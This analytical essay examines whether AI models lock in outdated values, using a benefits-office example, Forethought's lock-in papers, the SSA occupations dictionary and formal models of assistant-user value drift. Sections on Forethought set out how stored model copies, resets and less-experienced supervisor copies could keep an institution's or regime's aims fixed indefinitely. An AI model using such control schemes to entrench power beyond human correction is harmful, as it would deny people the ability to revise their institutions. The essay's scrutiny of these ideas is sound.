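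The score for prediction and coevolution is the sum, over all centuries, of the model's best match with that century or any later one. A model that matched one century perfectly and had nothing in common with the others would score 9 if that century were the 21st, but only 3 if it were the 15th. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, but this score counts whatever came later as progress, so a model would score higher for matching a later society even if that society had become crueller.

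Qiu and colleagues tried two strategies. One retrained the AI model on each century's preferences as they arrived, and the other projected the trend forward and trained on the forecast. Neither was clearly better at prediction. Retraining scored slightly higher, 31.7 to 31.3, with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Forecasting scored higher, 29.5 to 23.3, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to score the answers. The team calls these results exploratory.

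The experiment can't show how much freezing an AI model would slow change, because both strategies update the model every century and neither is compared with a model left frozen at the start. Qiu and colleagues also assume that people absorb an AI model's values much as a language model learns from new text. They cite evidence that opinionated models alter their users' beliefs, but a change in one user's beliefs is very different from a change in public opinion over a century.

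The historical models are also rather weak stand-ins. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval text, and the researchers acknowledge that the historical models have limited ability to reflect how values changed. Nearly all the documents are in English, and by the paper's counts about two-thirds of the text comes from a legal collection. Laws record what governments were prepared to enforce, which may not be what most people believed. Qiu studied the loop again with other colleagues in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, this time using data from real chatbot conversations.

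### Values that the developer writes down

Developers choose some of a model's values, though the value-lock argument attributes them mainly to old text. Late in training, developers use written guidance on how the model should behave, along with people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI calls its guidance the Model Spec and Anthropic calls its own a constitution, and both companies have published revised versions. A developer that disliked how its model portrayed families could write a sentence about treating married and unmarried parents alike and train the next version to follow it, without waiting for newer text to accumulate online. The model's values would then date partly from that editorial decision, which the developer could change again a month later.

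I think, therefore, of a model's values as having several dates.

 The text has one, the raters' judgements have another, and the written guidance has a third.

Some survey experiments suggest that instructions can change a model's answers. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as a member of the country in question, its match with Chinese opinion rose from 0.83 to 0.90 and its match with German opinion from 0.88 to 0.91. Daryani and colleagues found that naming a country moved the models' answers a long way across the map, but adding the year of the newest survey made almost no difference. Both teams gave their instructions in the prompt, so these results are only indirect evidence about guidance applied in training. They still suggest that telling a model to follow current norms would achieve little, and that a developer would do better to spell out the norm.

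Spelling out norms also has limits. For example, a model given a sentence about unmarried parents still relies on older text to judge whether a missing birth certificate looks suspicious. Someone at the developer also has to notice that a norm has changed. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that designers who write principles down in advance must either rely on their own moral beliefs, which could be mistaken, or find public principles, which are hard to agree on.

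The main reply to this objection is that only the developer can revise its guidance. The benefits office can add its own instructions, but the unmarried parents whose claims it delays can't do even that. The parents are about as locked in whether the suspicion came from an old newspaper or from a recent editorial decision. The developer might correct the suspicion next month, or might never hear about it.

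Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that AI systems should embody principles widely endorsed by the people whose lives they affect, and they recommend methods such as consulting citizens early enough to influence the design. This would give those people some say. But a consultation also captures views at a single date, so a panel that met in 2026 could not speak for the public of 2031 unless somebody convened it again.

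Even a good revision reaches the office only when the office adopts a newly trained model. An office that keeps an old version because it has been audited also keeps the guidance the developer trained into it. The audit may not reveal the problem because, as Bender and colleagues point out, an auditor has to know beforehand which social categories to check. A test designed in 2026 would not check for a form of unfairness that people recognised only later.

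## The case that fixed models let an institution preserve its aims on purpose

An office whose model still applies the attitudes of 2015 has usually kept them by accident, but some institutions want their aims to last because their founders worry about what later managers will do. In *AGI and Lock-in*, first posted in 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask how far AI could help such founders. This Forethought essay deals with lock-in in the strong sense.

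"AGI and Lock-In" claims only that AI could keep an institution's aims fixed for millions of years, and says little about how likely anyone is to try it. The paper argues that fixing those aims could turn out well or badly, since the methods that would protect a dictator's wishes would also protect a right to vote. Its argument assumes human-level AI, which is well beyond what courts and agencies use now.

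Suppose the legislature in the benefits example wants to preserve one aim of its 2027 act, that no household should lose money because its members look after one another. The statute can state this aim, but officials will interpret it, and their successors may care more about catching fraud. So the legislature pays to train a model on the debates over the act and on the drafters' answers to the model's questions about hundreds of borderline cases. It then stores the model's weights and orders the benefits office to consult the model before changing its guidance.

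### Storing a mind instead of a text

Forethought presents this kind of storage as an improvement on writing. People still read the Bible, but they can't ask its authors about later technology, and the authors didn't write enough for readers to infer what they would have thought. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that had learned how an institution's founders wanted their rules applied.

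Copies in many places would protect the system from fires and earthquakes. When a new kind of case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy, which had learned nothing since the founding, and ask it to judge. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill, restates the idea with the example of a dominant world power that wants to enforce a constitution forever. The world power trains an AI system to uphold the constitution, gives it the means of enforcement, and stores copies of the weights. Other AI systems learn as they work, so the world power reloads the original to check that they still have the same aims. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

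Human institutions have struggled to keep their aims fixed for long periods. Leaders die, staff have interests of their own, foreign armies invade and new technologies favour different values. AI staff would remove some of these causes, though Forethought is unsure how much ageing and death matter. The economist Bryan Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggested that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

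### How long a stored model would last

A stored bit (a 0 or a 1) occasionally flips by accident, for instance when a cosmic ray hits a memory chip. In a forum discussion of the Forethought essay, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a large file intact for a billion years. Finnveden replied in December 2022, using a rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit per day. His method is to store several copies of each bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day.

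The same method works for a model. A trillion 16-bit weights take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. With three copies, the daily repair fails for a particular bit only if at least two of its copies change on the same day. There are three possible pairs of copies, so the chance of this on any given day is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or 6.75 × 10⁻²². Multiplying by the number of bits in the model gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ uncorrected errors a day, or roughly one every 250,000 years.

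| Copies of each bit | Expected uncorrected errors a day | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | about 250,000 years |
| 5 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | about 5 quadrillion years |

These figures are calculated from an assumed error rate, not measured. Finnveden took the rate from an answer by the user kennytm on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. That answer relies on IBM studies from the 1990s, and modern hardware may differ a good deal. If errors were a thousand times more common, one would get past three copies about every three months, but with five copies the average wait would still be about five million years.

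The calculation also assumes that errors in different copies are independent, but a fire or a mistaken command to delete the file could destroy all the copies at once. Finnveden therefore proposes keeping the whole set at five sites. If each site had a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and staff replaced it within a day, the chance that at least one site was always working for a billion years would be about 99.96%. Five copies of each bit at five sites would require 25 times the original storage, or 50 terabytes for this model, which any government could afford.

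Failures at the sites must also be independent, and they wouldn't be if a legislature ordered every site to delete the model. Forethought accepts that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could still destroy the copies. Someone also has to supply electricity and replace worn-out drives.

Storing a model preserves its mistakes along with the institution's aims. If the model was wrong in 2027 about what the drafters meant, the office's copy would contain the same error in 2060.

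### Why learning could change the aim

Error correction keeps data unchanged and makes programs run correctly, but a system's aims could still shift as it correctly processes new information. Forethought therefore treats learning as a source of drift. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its habits. If its aims were stored in a separate file, learning wouldn't affect them, and keeping that file safe would preserve them. But people's values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI system's values might be too. Most aims also depend on other concepts, such as "household", whose meaning can change as the system learns.

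In the benefits office, a model that kept learning might review claims for ten years, many of them from families who exaggerate how much care they provide. It could gradually come to treat any mention of care as a warning sign, even though nobody had changed the office's aim.

An institution that feared its aims would drift as its AI systems learned would limit the power of systems that had been acting and learning for a long time, and give most control to those that had changed relatively little. Human organizations tend to do the reverse, promoting people partly for their experience.

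Forethought grants that constant resets would make the institution incompetent. Suppose that in 2060 a woman spends her evenings looking after her father by controlling a robot in his flat from a town 300 kilometres away. The office has to decide whether they form one household. The 2027 model's training data includes no such arrangement and none of the laws passed since. An employee who had followed those changes would understand the case better, but might also have come to think of care differently from the drafters. Letting the model learn could keep it from becoming less and less competent, but it might then drift in the same way.

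### Fresh supervisors for experienced workers

Forethought's answer is to let some systems learn what they need for their jobs, while less experienced copies supervise, test and frequently reset them. In research, for example, one copy might spend a long time on a problem, and copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new design. For difficult questions about the aim itself, the institution would start fresh copies of the original and brief them.

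A briefing can affect the result. One summary of the woman's case might describe the robot as her way of being at home with her father, and another as equipment that she provides for him. Forethought suggests three signs that new information has changed a system's values rather than just informed them:

- Its conclusion plainly contradicts the original aim. Any sensible reader of the 2027 act could notice this.
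- A less informed copy, given a fair summary of the conclusion, is confident that it breaks a rule the founders never wanted broken.
- The conclusion depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the arguments. The office can check by briefing many fresh copies in different ways and letting them compare their views.

If the copies still can't agree, the institution can choose a safe but imperfect option and keep its systems away from the troublesome argument. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical inquiry, or even all technological change, so that no unfamiliar cases arose. Forethought doesn't recommend this, but it is especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because even a stagnant one could last that long there. It considers the claims about storage solid and the claims about drift less certain, though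 it thinks it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid.

This answer is partly right. Human judges often work from recent rulings, so small changes can add up before anyone compares the result with the original rule. The benefits office could ask the 2027 model about the 2060 guidance, which would make a long series of small changes easier to see. The office would still have to decide whether those changes were drift or a sensible response to new circumstances.

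Voting among copies is less reliable for judgements than for bits. Suppose three judges each get one case in ten wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10%, and adding more judges who make those mistakes wouldn't help. Copies of one model have identical weights, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Giving the copies different briefings can reveal only the mistakes that depend on the briefing.

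Wei Dai raised a similar problem in the forum discussion of the Forethought essay. He imagined a civilisation devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible, in which an AI system finds a persuasive argument for a more efficient method. The argument is persuasive only because a flaw in reasoning is widespread among the civilisation's AI systems, and the new method produces something other than what the founders wanted. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter to block all such arguments.

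Finnveden replied that an institution could be "unreasonably conservative" and forbid its AI systems to do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, but added that this seemed a bad idea. Dai also questioned whether an institution could stop philosophy while allowing new technology, since using a technology safely often involves philosophical questions. The robot case involves both a new technology and a philosophical question. If the office refused every claim involving a robot, it would avoid reinterpreting the 2027 aim but fail the carers the aim was meant to protect.

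Another weakness is that supervisors who know less than the system they supervise may catch an attempt to cut off payments to every carer, but miss a slightly stricter reading of "household" that makes sense only to someone who knows the new law. Forethought says that such supervisors might not judge every action correctly but could prevent catastrophic ones. That may be enough for a regime mainly concerned with survival, but a benefits office usually goes wrong in smaller ways.

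Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in risks, accepts the claim about storage but sees resets as a possible way to end a lock-in. A system forced to restart would go back to knowledge and aims that no longer fitted the world, and other people or systems might act before it regained control. An institution would probably be much more vulnerable if a single system ran everything and had to restart without help than if it reset one system at a time and could have the others brief it.

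### Hanson's objection that software decays

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that digital storage would keep an institution's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. He adds that software doesn't die either, but its values often change and it "consistently rots".

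Hanson explained what he meant by rot in an earlier exchange with the computer scientist Daniel Lemire. He hypothesized that systems which adapt to their circumstances tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt again. Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, contrasted this with ordinary "bit rot", in which software stops working because nobody updates it. Lemire thought that updating could make software more flexible. For example, programmers have patched the Apache web server heavily, and Linux, which began as a way to run Unix on one kind of personal computer, later became the basis of Android.

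Nearly a year later, Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?* He distinguished content, which people can change without altering the rest of a system, from architecture, which they can't. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. He thought Linux and Apache had lasted because their core architecture suited a stable problem. When the problem changes enough, people usually have to start from scratch. Both men argue from examples rather than measurements of how software ages. In a 2025 interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, Hanson still held that large bodies of code inevitably rot.

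A stored model would be exposed to Lemire's kind of decay, because the computers and laws around it would change. Hanson's kind wouldn't affect the weights of a fresh copy, which hasn't adapted to anything since 2027. But if the office never changed the weights, it would have to account for thirty years of new laws and new kinds of household through briefings, document libraries and supervising software. These would be fitted to one model, so each addition would make that model harder to replace.

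Hanson's hypothesis therefore gives some support to lock-in in the weak sense, but counts against preservation over very long periods. The office might keep the old model for decades because replacing it was so expensive, then scrap the whole system. Whoever designed the next one would decide whether the 2027 aim survived. Forethought expects an institution to have its existing AI systems test their own replacements. Whether that would work depends partly on whether rot comes mainly from a shortage of skilled labour, which human-level AI could supply cheaply, or from something that more labour can't fix.

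### From ten years to a million

MacAskill's newer essay describes how an institution could start with much weaker protection. He imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity", although he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because powerful people might be able to change an arrangement but never want to.

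The argument depends heavily on each period being longer than the one before. Suppose the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each period. Their chance of still being in power after 17 periods is about 17%. If the first period lasts ten years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, leaders who last that long will have ruled for 1.3 million years, compared with 170 years if every period lasts ten.

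MacAskill thinks that human-level AI would give leaders several ways to make each renewal of their power last twice as long as the previous one, including much longer lives and the ability to design loyal successors. A benefits office that renews its model has no obvious way to do the same. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how much better or worse it could still turn out, will fall by about a third this century, and he expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. These estimates are his own judgement, not the output of a model. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, he argued against settling everything now, because trying to lock in today's best guesses could permanently entrench errors that people can't yet see.

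### Which premises apply to today's models

The premises about copying hold already, while those about running and defending an institution concern human-level AI.

| Premise | Today's models |
|---|---|
| An institution can store exact copies of the weights | Holds, if someone maintains the hardware and the software needed to run them |
| It can return the model to its original state | Holds, if it also removes any notes or memory added since |
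| A fresh copy can judge an unfamiliar case | Holds in part: the model will give an answer, but it may not be the one the founders would have given |
| Developers can give the model a precise aim | Doesn't hold reliably |
| AI can do all the institution's work and defend it | Doesn't hold |

Today's frozen models also ease the tradeoff between drift and incompetence. The benefits office can give the 2027 model new statutes through retrieval and start the next case from the same weights, so the model can use new facts without permanently learning them. The briefing can still affect the ruling, so whoever writes it gains some of the power that the legislature tried to give to the stored model. The legislature of 2060 could also repeal the requirement to consult the model. Loyal AI systems might prevent such a repeal under Forethought's assumptions, but in an ordinary agency the staff would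 carry it out.

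## The case that models are easier to change than human bureaucracies

If the legislature of 2060 repealed the order to consult the stored 2027 model, the benefits office could stop using it the same day. Changing the habits of caseworkers who had spent thirty years applying the old guidance would take much longer. Several researchers defend software on roughly these grounds. They accept that it can carry old prejudices and outdated rules into new decisions, but they think the officials who would otherwise make those decisions are harder to correct.

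### Two studies of discrimination

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) makes the comparison using two studies he worked on. In one, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented CVs. They gave half the CVs, chosen at random, a distinctively Black name. CVs with white names drew 50% more calls for interview.

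The other study, which he published in 2019 with Ziad Obermeyer and two colleagues, examined a program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The program had affected roughly 100 million people. It rated Black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients. This happened because its designers had measured sickness by what health systems spent on each person, and the United States spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are just as ill. Removing the bias would more than double the number of Black patients offered extra help.

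Finding the bias took far more work in the CV study than in the health study. For the CV study, the researchers collected advertisements every day, faxed in applications, set up voicemail numbers and waited months for employers to ring. For the health study, they could in effect test what the program would do with a patient hundreds of thousands of times and compare the results by race. A manager who prefers Brendan's CV to Jamal's may not know why. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), which Mullainathan co-wrote, explains that building an algorithm forces people to be more specific than human decision-makers usually are, which gives an investigator more to examine.

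The two cases also differed in how the bias could be fixed. The CV study showed that employers discriminated on average but didn't identify which ones did, and Mullainathan thinks training against unconscious bias has a modest effect at best. For the health program, his team and the manufacturer each built a corrected prototype. The team also offered health systems free help building an unbiased version. He says many accepted, but doesn't say how many had switched.

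The two cases aren't quite comparable, because one company made the health program and one poor choice of measure caused the problem, while thousands of separate employers read the CVs. A large agency falls between the two, since its head can issue an instruction to everyone. An agency can also change biased results without changing anyone's mind, for example by removing names from applications before staff see them.

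The optimists' argument applies only partly to language models. They are easy to test, because the benefits office could submit the same claim thousands of times, changing only whether the parents are married, and count the requests for extra proof. But no designer wrote a rule about unmarried parents that somebody could correct, and a new instruction may only partly remove the difference in treatment.

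Mullainathan's optimism depends on regulation, a condition that people who repeat his headline tend to leave out. He wants firms to store the data they use to build and test their programs, and a well-funded regulator with trained auditors to examine those records. In 2019 he wrote that the United States had no such system. Without one, a bias could be easy to fix and still last for years because nobody had looked for it. Behavioral Scientist's *How Algorithms Can Fight Bias Instead of Entrench It* adds that people sometimes can't recognise an algorithm's bias until circumstances change drastically.

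In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) criticize what they call the "Awful Human Argument", the claim that machines should decide because people decide so badly. They consider it far too optimistic for decisions about human beings. Their objection is mainly about the quality of the decisions, but a program could decide worse than an official and still be easier to change.

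### Human procedure as a flawed algorithm

Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, of the University of Pennsylvania, argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that government already runs on algorithms that are complex, opaque and prone to bias, the same faults critics find in its digital algorithms. They mean the workings of the human brain and the procedures through which legislatures, courts and agencies turn many people's judgements into one decision, both of which also fail and are hard for outsiders to examine.

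Coglianese, with contributions from Lai, lists human failings in a related report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Individual failings include being too easily persuaded and holding implicit racial and gender biases. The report covers the problems of group decisions separately, which matters here because an agency can be slow even when each person in it works quickly.

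Coglianese and Lai want officials to decide case by case whether to automate a task. Officials would check whether the task meets the basic conditions for machine learning to work and whether the software would demonstrably improve on what the agency does now.

When this argument is applied to lock-in, critics have to show that caseworkers would have dropped an outdated reading of "household" sooner than the assistant would.

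But calling both algorithms hides a difference in how they change. People who work from a manual can bend its rules, and whoever writes the next edition can learn from what they did. This happens often enough that political scientists have terms for it.

### Drift, layering and conversion

An older picture of institutions had them staying much the same for decades until a crisis overturned them. In the 2000s Jacob Hacker, Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney argued that a great deal of change is gradual, and that it can transform an institution while its formal rules look untouched. Streeck and Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) and Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) describe several ways this happens. Three of them bear on frozen models:

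- Drift occurs when a rule stays as it is while conditions move, so that its effects change. If prices rise by 3% a year, a savings limit of $3,000 is worth about $1,660 in the original money after twenty years, and it shuts out people whom the legislature never meant to exclude. Hacker used the idea to explain how American social programmes came to protect families against fewer of the risks they faced, although Congress had openly cut few of them.
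- Layering occurs when legislators or officials add new rules to old ones without removing the old ones. The office keeps its savings limit but adds an exemption for money set aside for a funeral, then another for a wheelchair.
- Conversion occurs when officials put an old rule to a new use. A home visit that began as a check for fraud becomes a way to find families who qualify for help they haven't claimed.

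A frozen model speeds up drift, or at least removes something that slows it. Caseworkers can soften an ageing rule. For example, one who thinks the $3,000 limit has become absurd may stop asking about small accounts. A model keeps applying the same rule in the same way, so the assistant asks about every account every time. But inattentive officials can also make drift worse, so this effect depends on the office having staff who notice and care.

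Layering remains possible and becomes easier, because adding the funeral exemption takes a sentence in the model's instructions or a new document in its library. An agency might come to prefer adding exceptions over revising the rule. After twenty years it could have a long list of exceptions, some of them conflicting, to a limit that nobody would still choose.

An AI assistant can make conversion harder for caseworkers and easier for managers. Caseworkers who turned the fraud visit into an offer of help relied on discretion, the freedom to decide how a rule applies to the family in front of them. They lose most of that freedom if the assistant decides what the visit is for and drafts the report. But a manager can now convert a rule almost at once by changing a few lines of the assistant's instructions. This could turn a service that looks for eligible families into one that looks for reasons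 to refuse them. Before, the manager would have had to persuade the staff, and some would have resisted or talked to a journalist.

A frozen model can therefore leave an agency able to change very fast from the top but hardly at all from below. Crootof's account of lock-in focuses on the loss of change from below, while Mullainathan's focuses on how easily leaders can make changes. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much real bureaucracies change from below and how quickly their leaders act when they have good reason to.

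### The dictionary of occupations

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs two disability benefit programmes, one for insured workers and one for people with very little income. By law, it can pay only people who can't do their past work or any other substantial work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy. To apply this rule, the agency needs to know which jobs exist and what they require.

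Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025) reports that SSA's main source of this information is the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the Department of Labor first produced in 1938 to help place people in jobs. In the 1960s, court decisions and a change in the law forced SSA to consider what work existed, and it judged the dictionary the best source available. Officials thus converted a tool for finding people work into one for deciding who was unable to work.

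The dictionary describes more than 12,000 occupations. The Department of Labor last updated it in 1991, but most of the entries date from 1977. According to its entry for an administrative clerk, the job may include taking dictation and operating a typewriter, adding machine or duplicating machine. In 1978, SSA adopted tables that combine an applicant's strength, age, education and work experience and, for some combinations, determine the outcome. These tables rely on even older data, counts of unskilled occupations from 1966.

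Officials use these materials in the last two steps of a five-step process. At step four, they decide whether the applicant could still do a job they held in the past five years, and at step five, whether the applicant could adjust to a different one. In 2022, 35.8% of initial refusals to insured workers and 44.2% of those to adults in the low-income programme rested on a finding that the person could do other work. The Congressional Research Service doesn't estimate how many of these findings would differ with modern data.

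The Social Security Administration (SSA) has tried to replace the Dictionary of Occupational Titles since 2008, when it set up an advisory panel. In 2011 it expected to start introducing a new system in fiscal year 2016. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed job requirements for the agency and published complete results in 2019 and 2024, and by then SSA had committed more than $300 million to the project. The House Ways and Means Committee's *After Mounting Pressure from Ways and Means Committee, Social Security Administration Moves* (2024) notes that SSA had planned to start using the survey in 2020 and that data already collected cost nothing to use.

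The old dictionary has nevertheless been very hard to remove. The Social Security Administration's (SSA) regulations take their definitions of "sedentary", "light" and "medium" work from it. The agency's *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project* explains that SSA first hoped to fit the new data to its existing policy with minimal change, then decided it needed new regulations.

New regulations led to a political fight. In 2025 SSA listed a rule that would have brought in the modern data, but the draft was also expected to change how an applicant's age counts. Critics warned that hundreds of thousands of people could lose benefits, Government Executive (2025) reported. SSA dropped the plan that November, according to Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025). The rule isn't among the fifteen in the agenda SSA released on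 3 July 2026, according to Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. The dictionary is still in use 35 years after its last partial update, and SSA has announced no date for replacing it.

Officials have made more progress on minor changes. A study commissioned by the Social Security Administration (SSA) found in 2011 that at least five of the listed jobs were obsolete, and Krause (2023), in *Update on Obsolete Jobs*, complained that the agency still refused to admit it twelve years later. In June 2024, SSA barred its adjudicators from citing 114 occupations as other work that an applicant could do. According to SSA's *Isolated Occupations We Will Not Use to Support a “Not Disabled” Finding*, staff looked for occupations with fewer than 1,000 workers in each of nine regions of the country in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They found 35 in the modern classification, which corresponded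 to 114 in the dictionary, including telegrapher, fur farmer and reptile farmer.

SSA's list of 114 jobs was a smaller change than it sounds. NOSSCR's *Two New Emergency Messages Address Reliance on Some Isolated and Obsolete Jobs*, written for lawyers and others who represent claimants, notes that many of the jobs are highly skilled and that SSA seldom relied on most of them. Adjudicators could also still use them at step four. SSA put the list in an emergency message with a retention date of 28 May 2026, which is less secure than putting it in its permanent manual.

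A companion message probably mattered more. In it, SSA required adjudicators to provide stronger evidence when they cited any of thirteen other occupations, including nut sorter and addresser, to deny a claim. SSA acted on these occupations because several courts had questioned whether the jobs still existed in large numbers.

In early 2025 SSA also made it easier to use sources other than the dictionary. In *It Bears Repeating* (2026), Rohlfing, a lawyer who represents claimants, tells colleagues to submit the new survey's data at the hearing and question the expert witness about them. On 28 October 2026, without new legislation, SSA rewrote its instructions on applicants who can do only some sedentary work. The ruling behind those instructions remains in force, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026).

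All of this is layering on top of drift. The agency is a poor baseline for critics of frozen models, because its staff have kept an outdated job list for 35 years despite complaints from Congress and the courts. An AI model that had held the same information for that long would be a standard example of technological lock-in.

The SSA case supports the optimists less than they might hope, because the delay didn't come from staff being unable to learn about modern jobs. The data existed, and a technician could have loaded them into a model in an afternoon, but the regulations would still have been written in the dictionary's terms. The Congressional Research Service expects that some people would gain benefits under the new system and others would lose them, so people would have fought over the change whether humans or models were reading the files. A model makes a decision quicker to carry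 out once someone has made it, but SSA took about thirteen years to get from the study of obsolete jobs to the 2024 messages, and hardly any of that time can have been spent telling the staff.

### What variety among officials contributes

The scrutiny of the thirteen questioned occupations, by contrast, did not start with SSA's leadership. Judges in different courts encountered nut sorting in individual cases, some doubted that the job was common, and the doubts built up until the agency responded nationally. The change required many people to look at similar cases and be free to disagree.

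With more caseworkers, it is more likely that at least one will try a better practice. Suppose a benefits office has 200 caseworkers, and each has a 1% chance each year of trying a better way to treat families who care for a relative. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them tries it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If all 200 desks use one frozen model, either every desk adopts the better way or none does. A language model's answers do vary a little from one run to the next, but no one is there to defend a chance variation to a supervisor or repeat it in the next case.

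This variety has drawbacks. Most departures from usual practice aren't improvements, and the bad ones hurt applicants. Two families in the same position get different answers because they saw different caseworkers, and this inconsistency is one reason people turn to software. Even when a caseworker finds a better practice, it may not spread beyond her own cases.

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that this can make a group's decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each of the people it replaces. If two employers hire with the same program, a strong candidate whom it underrates loses both jobs. Two human recruiters would make more mistakes, but different ones, so she would have a second chance.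 This result concerns accuracy at one time. A fairly direct inference is that monoculture also makes bad rules harder to notice and change, because an institution learns that a rule is wrong partly by seeing what happened to people who got a different answer.

An agency could try to restore the lost variety by using models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that this would restore much of it. The study covered more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or a design made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they had different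 designs and came from different companies. An agency that bought the best model from each of three suppliers might therefore get less variety than it expected.

The 60% agreement figure comes from test questions, which have right answers. The meaning of "household" in a hard case may not have one, so models could agree more or less often on contested readings. Officials aren't independent either, since they take the same courses, read the same manual and copy one another. Nobody has compared officials and models on the same claims over several years. If an office's caseworkers already decide nearly everything alike, a shared model would remove little variation.

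The table compares the three arrangements as an agency might run them. The entries for adaptive models apply to models that learn from the office's own cases.

| | Human bureaucracy | Frozen model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of change | New rules, court rulings, new staff, and officials who reinterpret old rules | New instructions or documents, retraining, replacement | All the frozen model's sources, plus whatever it picks up from use |
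| Speed | Weeks for an instruction, years for a habit, decades for a rule that other rules depend on | Hours for an instruction, but no faster than the agency when a regulation has to change first | Hours to months, without a separate decision for each change |
| Who can start it | Managers and legislators, but also caseworkers, judges and claimants' lawyers | Whoever controls the instructions, the library or the supplier's next version | Those who control the training, and users as a group, often without knowing it |
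| Visibility | High for published rules, low for habits | High for a logged change of version or instruction, low for the model's reading of a rule until someone tests it | Low, unless someone regularly compares new decisions with old ones |
| Uniformity | Low to moderate | High within a version | High if every office shares the model, lower if each office's copy learns separately |

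## Whether models that learn from their users entrench more or less

A model that learns from a benefits office's cases might pick up a change in how families live without anyone deciding to update it, but it might equally pick up the office's mistakes and repeat them with more confidence. Two formal models appear to disagree about which is more likely. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind find that an assistant that learns slowly from its users holds them to their old values, so faster learning reduces entrenchment. Qiu and colleagues find that an AI that learns from its users can lock a whole population into a false belief, while an AI that learns nothing from them can't.

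In both cases the researchers chose the values in their equations rather than measuring them, so the equations can show how entrenchment might work but not how much to expect.

### Keeping up with a society that changes

Tomašev and colleagues imagine a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Their basic model has three variables: E, the values that suit current conditions, which drift at a steady rate; V, the user's values; and M, the assistant's representation of the user's values.

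At each step the user learns from experience and moves a fraction w of the way towards E. The user also moves a fraction α of the way towards M, because the assistant's advice reflects its picture of them. The assistant, meanwhile, moves its picture a fraction λ of the way towards V:

- change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
- change in M = λ(V − M)

After a while the user follows E at a constant distance, equal to the speed at which E moves times a lag of (α + λ)/(λw) steps. A user with a lag of 40 steps holds the values that suited conditions 40 steps ago.

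The formula is easier to read as 1/w + α/(λw). The first term is the lag a user would have without an assistant, since people take time to learn. The second term is the lag the assistant adds, which grows as the assistant pulls harder or learns more slowly. The table uses α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the defaults in the paper's simulations.

| Assistant | λ | User's lag in steps | Assistant's lag in steps |
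|---|---|---|---|
| No pull from AI | – | 20 | – |
| Learns quickly | 0.1 | 40 | 50 |
| Learns slowly | 0.01 | 220 | 320 |
| Frozen | 0 | 669 after 1,000 steps and still growing | 1,000 after 1,000 steps and still growing |

The paper doesn't solve the case in the last row, an assistant that never learns, but the result follows from the same equations. If λ is 0, M stays where it started. The user is pulled toward both M and a moving society, and ends up moving at w/(α + w) of society's speed, which is one third with these values. The gap between the user and society therefore grows without limit, by two-thirds of the distance society moves at each step.

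A single change in society gives a similar result. If E jumps once and then stays constant, any assistant that learns at all eventually catches up, and so does its user. With a frozen assistant, the user moves a third of the way to the new value and stops. This also follows from the equations. In the paper's own simulations of 1,000 users and their assistants, recovery from a sudden change took much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

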